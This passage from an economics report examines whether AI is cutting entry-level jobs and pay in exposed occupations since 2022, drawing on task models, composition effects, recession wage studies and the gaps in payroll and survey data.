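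The evidence supports the model's predictions about wages better than its predictions about employment. Two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared between 1977 and 2018 were routine, so Autor and Thompson used only the 1977 job descriptions to calculate how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks. Pay rose in occupations predicted to require more expertise and fell by a similar amount in those predicted to require less. The predicted change in expertise was clearly linked to employment only when they excluded four occupations that had shrunk drastically, including telephone operators.

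The model doesn't fit telephone operators, because it assumes that people still do some tasks in every occupation. It may not fit beginners either, wherever AI can do nearly everything they are hired to do.

Software may also have reduced demand for accounting clerks by letting fewer of them handle all the accounts that businesses needed. Autor and Thompson accept that this is plausible, and their own estimates lend it some support. If higher requirements reduced employment only by reducing the supply of workers, the percentage fall in employment for each 1% rise in pay would equal the size of the elasticity of labour demand. On that assumption, their estimates imply an elasticity of about 2.9, far above the published average of 0.55 and about twice Fan's figure of 1.34. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that weaker demand was also removing jobs.

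Changes in expertise also explain only about 4% of the differences in pay growth that remain after accounting for the number of tasks and broad type of occupation. Autor and Thompson can't tell how much of the effect came from higher pay for the same people and how much from a change in who held the jobs. They call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive".

### Pay in exposed occupations since 2022

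Davis, the Dallas Fed economist, applied a similar idea to AI. American employment has grown about 2.5% since ChatGPT's release, but it has fallen 1% in the tenth of industries most exposed to AI. Average weekly pay in those industries rose 8.5%, compared with 7.5% nationally. In computer systems design, employment fell 5% and pay rose 16.7%. Across 205 occupations, Davis found no relation between AI exposure and wage growth since autumn 2022.

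A flat overall wage trend could hide gains in some occupations and losses in others. Davis separated occupations by their experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers' wages exceed entry-level wages in the same occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes estimates of both wages. The median premium is 40%. It is under 10% for fast-food cooks and ticket agents and over 100% for lawyers, credit analysts and marketing specialists. More exposed occupations tend to have higher premiums.

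Davis treats the experience premium as a sign of what kind of knowledge a job needs. People can learn codified knowledge from textbooks, and AI can reproduce much of it, while tacit knowledge comes from doing the work. Where experience barely raises pay, workers have little tacit knowledge to protect them, so AI can replace junior and senior workers alike. Where experience raises pay a lot, AI may replace juniors and make seniors more productive.

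The table shows how wage growth differs between occupations one standard deviation apart in AI exposure.

| Experience premium | Difference in wage growth (percentage points a year) | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.28 | Clearly negative |
| 40% (the median) | −0.05 | Can't be told apart from zero |
| 90th percentile | +0.2 | Probably positive, according to Davis |

The estimate changes linearly with the premium, so these figures imply that exposure stops lowering wage growth at a premium of about 50%, and that the 90th percentile is a premium of a little over 80%.

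The pattern fits the theory, but the effects are small. The −0.28 figure adds up to about 1% over three and a half years, and it applies to a premium that hardly any occupation has. For comparison, average wage growth in the 205 occupations was about 2.2 points above its pre-pandemic trend.

Davis concludes that the return to experience is rising in exposed occupations, but the analysis only tests whether average pay grew faster in occupations where the experience premium was already high. Average pay could have risen because seniors' pay grew faster than juniors', because both grew equally, or because these occupations stopped hiring juniors. Determining which of these happened would require tracking the premium over time.

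### Applying the model to beginners

In Autor and Thompson's model, everyone in an occupation does the same tasks, so there are no beginners. One way to include them is to treat junior and senior jobs as separate occupations, as the pair's essay *Beyond Job Displacement* does for software engineers. Writing routine code is the simple part of a senior engineer's job, which also includes designing systems, but it was the most expert work a junior engineer could offer. An AI tool that writes code should therefore raise the senior's pay and lower the junior's. The essay predicts that entry-level wages will fall but that there may be more entry-level jobs, because people who know what they want to build could enter the field without deep technical skill.

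The payroll data fit neither prediction, since young software developers have lost jobs while their pay has held up.

It fits better to suppose that junior and senior engineers belong to one occupation, in which juniors mostly did the simple tasks. When AI automates those tasks, employers want beginners who can already do some of the harder work. Fewer graduates qualify, and those who do are worth at least as much as before.

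Suppose 60 of every 100 graduates could do a junior job that paid $45,000. After AI takes over the simple tasks, only 30 can do the job, and it pays $48,000. The other 30 find work elsewhere at $36,000. Starting pay in the occupation has risen 7%, but the average pay of the 60 graduates has fallen 7%, to $42,000. A study of the occupation would find higher pay and fewer jobs, even though half of the 60 graduates now earn a fifth less than they would have before.

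Rost and Stephany call this "seniorisation". They cite Westby and colleagues, who found that junior software vacancies fell relative to senior ones after ChatGPT appeared. Employers also asked for more experience, problem-solving and communication in the junior roles that remained. The consultancy PwC reports that employers are seven times more likely to ask for traditionally senior skills, such as leadership, in the junior roles most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. Early-career vacancies overall have stayed flat in highly exposed sectors, while entry-level roles with these higher requirements have grown 35% since 2019.

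### Whether AI is raising or lowering the bar

AI can also make a job easier to enter by reducing the skill a person needs to do its tasks. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) add this possibility, which Autor and Thompson leave out, in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*. For example, a nurse practitioner using AI might take on parts of a diagnosis that used to require a doctor. Hosseini and Lichtinger had language models rate 19,265 tasks with and without such help, and found that occupations with almost the same AI exposure differ greatly in how many more people could now do the work. An exposure score therefore can't show whether pay should rise or fall.

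In one simulation, easier entry narrows the wage gaps between occupations by about 9% in the long run, and 80% of that narrowing takes nine years. If AI is letting more people into some exposed occupations, most of the effect on pay could still be to come.

The most direct test so far is Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey's analysis of hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries, from before and after ChatGPT's release. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), advertisements fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many tasks exposed to AI. Wages rose where AI could do the simpler tasks and fell where it could do the expert ones, as with junior software engineers. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the fall in wages more cautiously, saying only that advertised pay did not rise.

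The wage results support the model, but the employment results do not. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the same study only the automation of expert tasks predicted job losses, whereas the model predicts growth in occupations that lose expert tasks. PwC's *AI's surprising impact on job creation and wages* (2026) likewise finds faster growth in jobs where AI takes over routine work, which the model predicts will shrink. PwC's method draws on Klein Teeselink and Carey's, so the two results are not independent.

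An ordinary change in demand for workers would explain the pattern better. That demand seems to rise where AI makes the remaining work more valuable and fall where AI replaces the valuable part of the work.

PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) estimates that AI is lowering the expertise needed in about half of advertised jobs and raising it in only about a quarter. If that is roughly right for the jobs that young Americans have been losing, the task model predicts that starting pay in those jobs should fall more often than it rises, which limits how much of the flat pay the model can explain.

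### What rigid wages would not produce

Both the task account and the rigidity account can explain why entry-level jobs disappear while starting pay stays level. But if AI has taken the simple tasks, the pay of people already in the occupation should rise and employers should ask more of beginners, whereas rigid wages alone give no reason to expect either change.

| | Entry-level jobs | Starting pay | Pay of experienced staff | What employers ask of beginners |
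|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes the expert part of junior work | May rise | Falls | Rises | Less |
| AI takes the simple tasks and beginners must do harder ones | Fall | Stays level or rises | Rises | More |
| Demand falls and wages are rigid | Fall | Stays level | No reason to rise | No change in the work |
| American payroll data | Fell | Little clear change | No clear rise | Not recorded |

The evidence on experienced staff mostly counts against the task account. In the payroll data, pay for workers who stayed in their jobs grew slightly more slowly in exposed work. Starting pay for older recruits rose a little faster there, and Davis's result for high-premium occupations also favours the task account, but both effects are small.

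Managers' plans don't suggest that demand will soon push up experienced workers' pay either. Rost and Stephany preregistered the hypothesis that managers would expect AI to increase their hiring of experienced staff, but on average the managers expected AI to reduce it.

The evidence on requirements is more favourable, but it has a second explanation. An employer with many applicants at a fixed wage can be choosy, and may ask for two years' experience simply because people who have it are applying. Observing what employers do when applicants become scarce would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the work has changed, employers will keep the higher requirements and offer more money to fill the jobs, but if they were only being choosy, they will drop the requirements first.

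When wages are rigid, more vacancies would help the people who can't get jobs. But if automation has changed the work, the people turned away no longer meet the hiring standard, so more vacancies at the same salary would not help them.

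## How can average pay hold up when starting pay is flat or falling?

Average pay can change even when the pay of any given worker or job stays the same, because different people have jobs or people have different jobs. Economists call this a composition effect. Hiring fewer beginners can cause one, which could explain some of the flatness in pay in exposed occupations.

### A firm that halves its hiring

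Suppose a firm has 40 new hires on $50,000 and 60 people in their second or third year on $60,000. Its average pay is $56,000. The next year it hires only 20 beginners and nothing else changes. The average rises to $57,500, although every job pays what it did before. If the firm also cuts starting pay by 5%, to $47,500, the average is $56,875, which is still 1.6% higher than at the start.

The cut in starting pay lowers the average by $1,000, because beginners were 40% of the staff and each now earns $2,500 less. The change in the mix raises it by $1,875, because beginners' share of the staff drops by 15 percentage points and experienced people now earn $12,500 more than they do. The two add up to the $875 increase. The general formula is

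change in average pay = Σ *s*<sub>0</sub> · (*w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>0</sub>) + Σ (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>0</sub>) · *w*<sub>1</sub>

where each sum runs over the groups of workers, *s*<sub>0</sub> and *s*<sub>1</sub> are a group's share of the staff before and after, and *w*<sub>0</sub> and *w*<sub>1</sub> are its average pay before and after. The first sum is the within-group part (−$1,000 here) and the second is the mix part (+$1,875).

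The split depends a little on the choice of weights, but the total is always $875. Using the new shares in the first sum and the old pay in the second gives parts of −$625 and +$1,500. Some researchers average the two versions.

This firm would have to cut starting pay by 12%, to $44,000, before its average pay fell back to $56,000. But the effect doesn't last. The table continues the example for two more years, assuming that three in four beginners stay for a second and third year and then move on.

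| | New hires | Second- and third-year staff | Average if starting pay stays at $50,000 | Average if starting pay falls to $47,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 60 | $56,000 | $56,000 |
| Year 1 | 20 | 60 | $57,500 | $56,875 |
| Year 2 | 20 | 45 | $56,923 | $56,154 |
| Year 3 | 20 | 30 | $56,000 | $55,000 |

By the third year, the smaller intakes have reached every level of the firm, so beginners are 40% of the staff again and the average drops by the $1,000 that the pay cut alone would have caused. In a whole occupation, where careers last decades, this takes much longer. The 22-to-25 age group turns over completely every four years, so much of the effect should have worn off by mid-2026 at firms that cut hiring once, in 2023. It continues at firms that have kept cutting.

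The effect is also fairly small within so narrow an age group. Suppose half of the 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed jobs are new hires, who earn 10% less than the other half, and the 19% shortfall in the payroll data consists entirely of missing new hires. The group's average pay then rises by 1.2%. If starting pay also falls by 6%, the size of the textbook benchmark, the net effect is a fall in average pay of only 0.9%. A substantial cut in starting pay could therefore barely show in the age group's average, so the payroll study's separate figures for job-stayers and new hires matter, even though they are imprecise.

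### What averages concealed in past recessions

Economists ran into this problem long before AI, in research on recessions. Many models predict that real pay falls when unemployment rises, yet average real pay in the United States had hardly responded to unemployment since the 1960s. In *Measuring the Cyclicality of Real Wages* (working paper 1992, journal article 1994), Solon, Barsky and Parker followed the same people from year to year instead of comparing averages, and found that their real pay fell substantially in recessions, even for men who stayed with the same employer.

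In the recession of the mid-1970s, unemployment rose from 5.6% in 1974 to 8.5% in 1975. Between those two years, growth in individual men's real pay dropped by about five percentage points, while growth in the national average rose by almost one point, according to the yearly figures that accompany the 1994 article.

Solon and colleagues attribute this to how statisticians calculate average hourly pay, which is total pay divided by total hours, so people who work more hours count for more. Low-paid workers lose the most hours in a recession, so they count for less in the average just as everyone's pay is weakening. The researchers concluded that theories of why real wages barely fall in recessions might be unnecessary. The same could be true of some explanations for flat pay in exposed occupations.

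*How Important Are Composition Effects for Aggregate Wage Growth?* (Cline, Rich and Tracy, 2026) restates the finding that when unemployment rose by one percentage point, average real hourly pay fell by about 0.6%, but the pay of individual workers fell by about 1.2%. The average therefore hid roughly half of the fall in individual workers' pay.

Later American recessions look similar in the Current Population Survey. Daly and Hobijn (2016), in *The Intensive and Extensive Margins of Real Wage Adjustment*, split the growth of full-time workers' median real weekly earnings between 1980 and 2015 into two parts. One comes from people who had full-time work at both ends of a year, and the other from people moving into and out of it. For each extra point of unemployment:

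- annual earnings growth for those who stayed in full-time work was 0.22 points lower
- movement into and out of full-time work raised the median's growth by 0.09 points
- the growth of the median as a whole was therefore only about 0.12 points lower, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero

People entering full-time work normally hold down median full-time pay. About 80% of those who came from part-time work, self-employment or outside the labour force earned less than the median. In the Great Recession, many low-paid workers left full-time work and entry almost stopped, so movement into and out of full-time work pushed the median up for the first time in the data. A firm that stops hiring beginners raises its own average pay in the same way.

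*Composition and Aggregate Real Wage Growth* (Daly and Hobijn, 2017) attributes most of the puzzling behaviour of average real pay to changes in who has a job. Its 2016 draft, *Composition, Selection, and Aggregate Real Wage Growth*, adds that this effect has grown over time, raising average pay more in the 2001 recession than in the early 1990s recession, and more again in the Great Recession.

Cline and colleagues dispute how much of this comes from composition. In survey data for 1984 to 2022, they also find that individuals' pay growth is more sensitive to unemployment than growth in average hourly pay. But they attribute 95% of the difference to how an average weights raises, not to who joins or leaves. Suppose a worker on $30,000 gets a 10% raise and a worker on $90,000 gets 2%. The average of the two raises is 6%, but the average wage rises by only 4%, because the larger salary is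 three-quarters of their combined pay. In a recession, raises shrink most for low earners, whose raises count for little in the average wage.

The answer depends on how the state of the labour market is measured. Cline and colleagues prefer to measure how far unemployment is above its normal level. When they use the change in unemployment instead, as earlier studies did, composition explains the whole difference. They accept that composition effects can be very strong when unemployment changes rapidly, as it did at the start of the pandemic.

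The dispute matters less here than it might seem, because average pay responds weakly to what happens to low earners on either view. The gradual loss of entry-level jobs since 2022 also looks more like the quieter periods that Cline and colleagues emphasise, in which composition effects are modest. Between 2001 and 2022, changes in who was working, and for how many hours, lowered average hourly pay growth by about 0.6 percentage points a year, largely because newcomers earn less than the people they replace. If a slump in entry-level hiring removed half of that drag, average pay would rise about 1% more over three and a half years. This estimate is crude, since the 0.6-point figure covers workers of all ages and occupations.

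### Exposed occupations since ChatGPT

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, offer the most direct evidence of a composition effect in the AI era. They had three language models rate how much of each occupation's work AI could do at four stages, from the machine learning that preceded ChatGPT to the AI agents of 2026. They then used the Current Population Survey to compare occupations whose scores rose a lot with those whose scores rose less, between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026. One standard deviation is about 12 points on their 100-point scale, roughly the gap between the average office-support occupation and the average computer occupation.

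For each standard deviation, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8%, while total employment showed no clear change. The 8% figure depends on the two most recent quarters, and comparisons that end in 2025 give 3% to 5%. The number of graduates aged 30 to 49 rose by about 4.5%. Among full-time workers, the share under 30 fell by 1.6 percentage points and the share with a bachelor's degree rose by 1.8 points. In the years before ChatGPT, the same comparison showed no clear shift in age and a much smaller shift in education.

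Average real hourly earnings in more exposed occupations rose by 1.94 log points (about 2%) per standard deviation of exposure. But when Dominski and colleagues compared workers of the same age, sex, race, education and region, pay was almost unchanged (−0.09 log points). They conclude that average pay rose because exposed occupations now employ older and more educated people.

The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison behind it is weaker than it looks, because the two analyses differ in more than how they account for workers' characteristics. The first measures the change over three years. The second uses every month since January 2023 and raises each occupation's exposure score as each new generation of AI arrives. Dominski and colleagues also ran the second analysis on occupation averages, without adjusting for workers' characteristics. The table gives their estimates for real hourly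 earnings, in log points per standard deviation, with 95% margins of error.

| Analysis | Unit | Change in real hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Change over three years | Occupation averages by quarter | +1.94 (±1.6) |
| Change over three years | Occupation averages by half-year | +0.49 (±1.2) |
| Step by step since 2023 | Occupation averages by quarter | −0.12 (±1.4) |
| Step by step since 2023 | Individuals with the same characteristics | −0.09 (±1.3) |

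The last two rows give the like-for-like comparison, and adjusting for workers' characteristics makes almost no difference between them. So the fall from +1.94 to −0.09 comes mostly from the change of method. Dominski and colleagues say that the difference between the two kinds of analysis does not isolate changes in the workforce. They also call earnings the least robust of their main results, because the rise is no longer statistically significant when they allow for industry or remote work.

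There is stronger evidence for the change in the workforce than for its effect on pay, but we can estimate that effect roughly. Suppose that within an occupation graduates earn 30% more than non-graduates, and people under 30 earn 25% less than older colleagues. The shifts in age and education would then raise average full-time pay by a little under 1%. Dominski and colleagues measured a rise of 2.6% for full-time workers, so these shifts could explain about a third of it. The rest may be noise or higher pay for experienced staff.

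The result is different over a longer window that starts in October 2021. In the step-by-step analysis, real pay for a given type of worker is clearly lower, by 1.2% per standard deviation of exposure. The occupation averages show a fall of 1.4%, so changes in the mix of workers hid little here either. But this window includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when pay rose quickly in low-wage service jobs that AI hardly affects, and that alone could make exposed occupations look worse.

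For workers under 30, the three-year estimate is a 0.6% rise in real hourly earnings per standard deviation, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points. The estimate doesn't suggest a fall, but a fall of 2% or more is within the margin of error.

The mix of young workers has changed too. The number of under-30s without a degree fell by about 10% per standard deviation, and the number with one fell by about 3%, though the estimate for graduates is imprecise. If half of young workers had degrees at the start and earned 30% more than the rest, this shift would raise young workers' average pay by only about 0.5%.

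The mix of occupations may matter more. Customer service representatives account for 35% of the young workers lost in the most exposed quarter of occupations, while computer occupations contribute very little to the overall decline. The young people who remain in exposed work are therefore more likely to be in better-paid occupations. If 30% of a group work in customer service on $38,000 and the rest earn $60,000, average pay rises by 2% when customer service shrinks to 25% of the group. The payroll study's charts show averages for fifths of all occupations, so this effect could influence them.

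Composition effects of 1% or 2% could make young people's pay look flat when it has fallen by 2% or 3%. They are too small to hide a 6% fall in the pay of all young workers, unless several occur at once.

### When experienced staff leave

Composition effects can also push the average down. If the firm in the first example still hires 40 beginners at $50,000 but lays off 20 of its 60 experienced people, average pay drops from $56,000 to $55,000, even though nobody who still works there has taken a pay cut.

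In the American recovery after 2009, changes in who was working held down measured wage growth. In *What's up with wage growth?*, a San Francisco Fed letter, Daly, Hobijn and Pyle (2016) describe how well-paid baby boomers were retiring while lower-paid people who had lost work in the recession took new full-time jobs. Wage growth therefore looked weak partly because the labour market was recovering. Recessions can also hold down average pay when they hit well-paid industries such as construction and heavy manufacturing.

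AI could have the same effect in exposed occupations if it began to replace experienced staff as well as beginners. Dominski and colleagues find a hint of this in unemployment among graduates who last worked in the more exposed occupations, which rose by about half a percentage point per standard deviation of exposure in every age group. But the number of graduates in their thirties and forties working in those occupations was also rising, so for now the changes in age and education still tend to raise average pay. Neither flat average pay nor a future fall in it would show whether anyone's pay in an exposed occupation had been cut.

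### Choosier hiring

When more people apply for each entry-level job, a firm can hire stronger candidates for the same salary. Starting pay then looks flat, even though an applicant of a given ability has to accept lower pay than before.

Suppose the firm usually hires 20 strong graduates at $54,000 and 20 ordinary graduates at $46,000, so the average starting salary is $50,000. Now it has twice as many applicants per job and hires only 20 people, all of them strong, at 5% less than strong graduates used to get. Average starting pay rises to $51,300, even though strong graduates earn less and ordinary ones are no longer hired. The table shows the effect on different measures of pay, assuming the firm also has 60 experienced staff who earn $60,000 throughout.

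| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Average pay at the firm | +3.3% |
| Average pay, with beginners still counted as 40% of staff | +0.9% |
| Average starting pay | +2.6% |
| Pay of second- and third-year jobs | 0% |
| Starting pay for a strong graduate | −5% |

The work has not changed in this example. In the previous section's example, AI takes over the simple tasks and fewer graduates can do what remains. Both examples end with fewer and better beginners on higher average pay, so average starting pay can't be used to tell them apart. The firm's pay for a graduate who could have done the job both before and after falls in this example, but holds steady or rises in the previous one.

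Researchers rarely see how good a recruit is, but the recession studies suggest that unrecorded differences between workers matter a great deal. Daly and Hobijn report in a draft that people who move from unemployment into full-time work earn about 12.5% less than others earned before moving from full-time work into unemployment. Almost all of that gap remains after accounting for standard characteristics such as education, and it widens in recessions. The gap would distort average pay whether it reflects differences that surveys don't record or employers letting go of people whose pay had risen above what they were worth and hiring others for less.

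If employers have become choosier about beginners since 2022, this would distort starting pay the most, and starting pay is the figure that matters most here. The possible cutback in lower-paid engineers and the higher requirements for junior roles would both fit with choosier hiring. But no study of AI-exposed work has yet compared the ability of beginners hired before and after ChatGPT, so the size of the effect is unknown, and the 5% in the example is only an illustration.

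### Ways to correct an average

Researchers can remove composition effects in three main ways, each of which solves a different part of the problem. They can follow the same worker over time, follow the same job, or reweight the data to restore the original mix of workers.

Following the same workers over time, as Solon and colleagues did, removes the effect of people joining and leaving, but it also leaves out people in their first job. In the first example, a researcher using this method would miss the cut in starting pay when it happened. A year later, beginners hired on $47,500 would move up to $60,000, a raise of 26%, compared with 20% for earlier beginners. The cut in starting pay would therefore make pay growth look faster.

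Individual raises also include the reward for gaining experience, so they are a poor measure of the market for a given kind of work. In Cline and colleagues' data, the average worker's pay grew 8.2% a year while average hourly pay grew 2.9%. Comparing people of the same age in more and less exposed jobs removes much of this effect, but it doesn't help if the people who stayed in their jobs were the ones whose work had held its value. The Current Population Survey also loses anyone who moves, because it samples addresses. Studies cited by Daly and Hobijn find that the resulting bias is modest, but people in their early twenties move more than most.

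Tracking advertisements for the same job over time, as Hazell and Taska do, would reveal the cut in starting pay immediately. It would also keep a shift from customer service to software jobs from looking like a raise. This matters because differences between jobs account for more than 90% of the variation in posted wages in Hazell and Taska's data.

But pay figures that track the same job over time can miss changes in who is hired for it. If a firm becomes choosier but keeps the posted salary at $50,000, the figures show no change. Daly and colleagues point out that even the Employment Cost Index, a government measure designed to keep the mix of jobs constant, can be affected by changes in who holds them. The work can also change while the title stays the same. A "junior analyst" who used to clean data may now check an AI model's output, so an unchanged salary for that title would be pay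 for a different job.

Reweighting keeps everyone in the data but changes how much each person counts. In the first example, a researcher would give each of the 20 new beginners twice the weight of each experienced worker, so that beginners again make up 40% of the total. The average is then $55,000, which isolates the $1,000 fall caused by lower starting pay. Dominski and colleagues use similar logic when they compare workers of the same age and education.

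Reweighting can correct only for changes in the mix of workers that the data record. In the example of choosier hiring, reweighting by career stage still gives a 0.9% rise, because strong and ordinary graduates look identical in a dataset that records only age and education. Daly and Hobijn's 12.5% gap suggests that the unrecorded part of the change in mix can be larger than the recorded part. Payroll records that lack education are weaker than surveys in this respect.

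Reweighting also assumes that the beginners a firm still hires are representative of those it would otherwise have hired. That is a strong assumption when a firm hires 20 beginners instead of 40. When it hires none, there are no starting salaries to reweight.

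## Who is missing from the pay data, and does that hide a fall?

Reweighting can restore the original mix of workers only if the data still include some workers of each kind. In selective exit, workers, jobs or firms leave a dataset for reasons related to their pay. Those that remain are unrepresentative, and no calculation on their records can fully correct for this.

Suppose ten workers at firms in a payroll sample earn $60,000 each. Two of them lose their jobs and take others at $45,000 with employers outside the sample. The eight workers left in the sample still earn $60,000, so its average hasn't changed, but the original ten now earn $57,000 on average, 5% less than before. Following the same workers over time doesn't reveal the fall, because the sample has no later wage for the two whose pay dropped.

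Whether pay in the occupation has fallen depends on where the two missing workers went. If they are still junior accountants but now work at small firms that pay less, the average pay of junior accountants has fallen and the sample doesn't show it. If they now work in shops, junior accountants' pay is unchanged and only the two workers are worse off.

Whole firms can go missing from the data too. If a struggling company cuts junior pay in 2024, then closes or moves to a cheaper payroll provider in 2025, a researcher who keeps only firms with records in every month will exclude its 2024 pay cut as well. Grigsby and colleagues found that shrinking firms were more likely to cut pay, so the missing firms may well be those where pay was weakest. The effect on average pay is modest, though, unless many firms leave. If the missing firms employed a tenth of the workers and their pay ended up 10%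 lower than elsewhere, the true average would be only 1% below the average at the remaining firms.

Data on starting pay cover only the beginners who are still worth hiring. In the earlier example, AI reduced the break-even wage for a beginner from $45,000 to $10,000. Nobody takes a job at $10,000, so the data don't show the fall in what employers would pay.

Few of the missing entrants seem to be out of work. Meng and Chen found in government survey data that 72.3% of 22-to-25-year-olds had a job between January and October 2022, and 72.0% between July 2025 and September 2026. If AI has kept many young people out of exposed occupations, most of them are probably earning a wage in other occupations.

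### What the payroll panel leaves out

The main ADP panel includes only firms with records for every month since January 2021. Employment at these firms grew 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% in the official count of jobs outside farming. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues let firms enter and leave the ADP sample, employment fell 3.7%. They suggest that the panel grows quickly because its firms are the ones that survived. But the larger sample is not a better guide to the economy, because a client that changes payroll provider looks the same as one that closes.

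The panel also has very few firms with under ten employees, and none that started after January 2021. Larger firms usually pay more for similar work, so if young people now find jobs mainly at small firms, they probably earn less than the panel suggests. They are unlikely to be finding work at start-ups built around AI, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that these firms have leaner and more senior staff.

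The pay data include only full-time workers. If a firm hires a beginner for 25 hours a week instead of the 40 it used to offer, that worker is left out, so the data don't show their much lower yearly pay.

Roughly 30% of workers have no job title on record, and the researchers exclude those whose title they can't fill in from other months. Beginners who stayed only briefly have few other months of records, so the exclusions probably affect beginners more than longer-serving staff. The share of missing titles has followed similar trends across age groups and differs more between sectors. Nobody can check directly whether it differs by AI exposure, because the exposure score depends on the title.

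The size of the measured decline in jobs depends on how the researchers fill in missing job titles. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell 12% by June 2026 in the main version. The decline was 8% when they left missing titles blank and 7% when they used only earlier records.

None of these exclusions necessarily distorts the trend in pay. If small firms always paid 15% less than large ones, leaving them out would overstate average pay but not its growth. The trend is distorted if young people in exposed occupations have moved out of the panel's coverage more than others have, or if pay outside the panel has fallen faster than pay inside it.

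### Checks on jobs and checks on pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar employment patterns when they dropped several of these restrictions, but they did not repeat the pay analysis in the same way.

| Check | Result for young workers' jobs | Result for base pay |
|---|---|---|
| Let firms enter and leave the sample | Similar pattern | Not reported |
| Include part-time and temporary workers | Similar pattern | Not reported |
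| Leave missing job titles blank | Same pattern, smaller fall | Not reported |
| Compare with the American Community Survey | Much smaller gap for 2022–24 | Not reported |
| Look only at people who stayed with their employer | Does not apply | Slightly slower growth in exposed jobs at all ages |
| Look only at new hires | Does not apply | No clear relation to exposure for young workers |

The employment checks are reassuring about jobs but provide little evidence about pay. Firms that left ADP could have cut as many entry-level jobs as the firms that stayed and also cut pay, and the employment check would give the same result. The two pay checks address changes in who works at the panel's firms, so they can't show what people earn after leaving those firms.

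The best evidence on how many people might have left comes from comparing the ADP panel with the American Community Survey. For 2022 to 2024, the gap in young workers' employment growth was 0.132 (13.2 percentage points) in the panel and 0.022 in the survey. Limiting the survey to full-time civilian employees gives 0.019, so the panel's focus on full-time staff explains almost none of the difference.

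If moves to firms outside the panel account for the whole difference, about 11 in every 100 young people in the most exposed occupations work at such firms. If they earn 20% less than they would have at the panel's firms, average pay for the whole group would be about 2% lower than the panel shows. That is about a third of the 6% fall that the textbook benchmark predicts.

The breakdown by sector suggests that less of this happened in the kinds of office work most associated with AI. The two sources nearly agree in professional services, information and finance. If many young people had moved from big banks and consultancies to small ones, the survey would have counted them and its gap would be smaller. But the survey's margin of error is about 0.14 either way, so a fair amount of movement could go unnoticed.

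Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration. In these sectors, the survey shows employment of young workers rising 13% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and falling 12% in the least exposed fifth, although the new survey weights account for part of this. The sectors employ 24% of young workers in the survey but only 16% in the panel. Some young people may have taken office jobs in hospitals, schools and government instead of at private firms, but neither comparison shows what those jobs pay.

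The Census records that Meng and Chen use cover private employers of every size and age, so they would show a shift towards small firms within the same industry. Meng and Chen estimate that young hires' earnings fell 2.7 points more in exposed industries. Such a shift would push earnings in that direction, but the estimate's margin of error includes zero. Even these records can't include a wage for a beginner whom nobody hired. If an industry in a given state hires no young workers in a quarter, the records contain no starting pay for it, however little employers would have offered.

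### What household surveys can show

A household survey can reach people wherever they work, including at small firms and in part-time jobs, and it also counts people without work. The Current Population Survey is the main monthly survey of this kind in the United States, but it has very little pay data on young people in any single occupation.

Interviewers contact each household eight times over 16 months but ask about pay only in the fourth and eighth interviews, according to NBER's *Current Population Survey (CPS)* page. Each month's pay figures therefore come from a quarter of the sample. The figures also exclude the self-employed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings Technical Note*. Of the 23 to 48 young software developers in the survey each month, only about 6 to 12 report a wage, or perhaps 70 to 145 over a year.

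If a researcher has 100 wages from each of two years, and pay within the group has a standard deviation of 30%, the margin of error for the change in average pay is about plus or minus 8%. That is too wide to detect a 6% fall. Narrowing the margin to 6% would take about 190 wages from each year. Comparing the change with the change in another occupation or age group would widen the margin again.

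The survey is also becoming less precise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports that the response rate has fallen from the low 90s to the upper 60s over 15 years. Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago. Nobody collected the October 2025 data because of the government shutdown, and the Atlanta Fed's *More than missing data* (2026) reports that households seem to have been less willing to respond since.

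Non-response can be selective too. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys* notes that young people are less likely to respond and more likely to be unemployed. Statisticians make up for the missing responses by giving more weight to the young people who do respond, but this doesn't correct for differences between them and those who don't. The surveys could still undercount, for example, recent graduates who moved back home after failing to find work.

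Another limit is that the data assign no occupation to first-time job seekers, the people who matter most here. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Population Survey* handbook, the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job and calls those who have never worked "new entrants". A graduate who has spent a year looking for a first job as an analyst therefore belongs to no occupation, exposed or not. Interviewers also don't ask unemployed people what they earned in their last job.

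Meng and Chen find that unemployment among young people in exposed occupations has not risen compared with other occupations and older workers. The estimate is 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.4. This is less reassuring than it appears, because the estimate includes young people who lost an exposed job but not those who never got their first one.

The survey is more useful for broad groups. Meng and Chen find that between the first ten months of 2022 and the period from July 2025 to September 2026, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 12% relative to other occupations and to workers aged 30 to 49. The margin of error is about 11 points. The number of young people in exposed occupations hardly changed, while the number in other occupations grew by about 8%.

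The estimate shrinks to 2%, and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, when every combination of occupation, state and month counts equally instead of being weighted by employment. This version includes only combinations in which the survey recorded someone working, so an occupation that loses its last young worker in a state drops out of the calculation there. The estimate may be smaller partly for this reason, and partly because equal weighting gives small, noisy groups more influence.

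The best way to study pay with the survey is to combine many occupations and years, as Dominski and colleagues did. Even then, their estimate for workers under 30 had a margin of error of about 3.4 points.

### How much could the missing workers hide?

Nobody knows what the missing workers would have earned, but we can calculate how much difference they could make. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a way to do this while studying Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. A lottery decided who could enrol, so those who could and those who couldn't were alike at the start. But the programme also affected who had a job, so comparing the wages of those in work could mislead.

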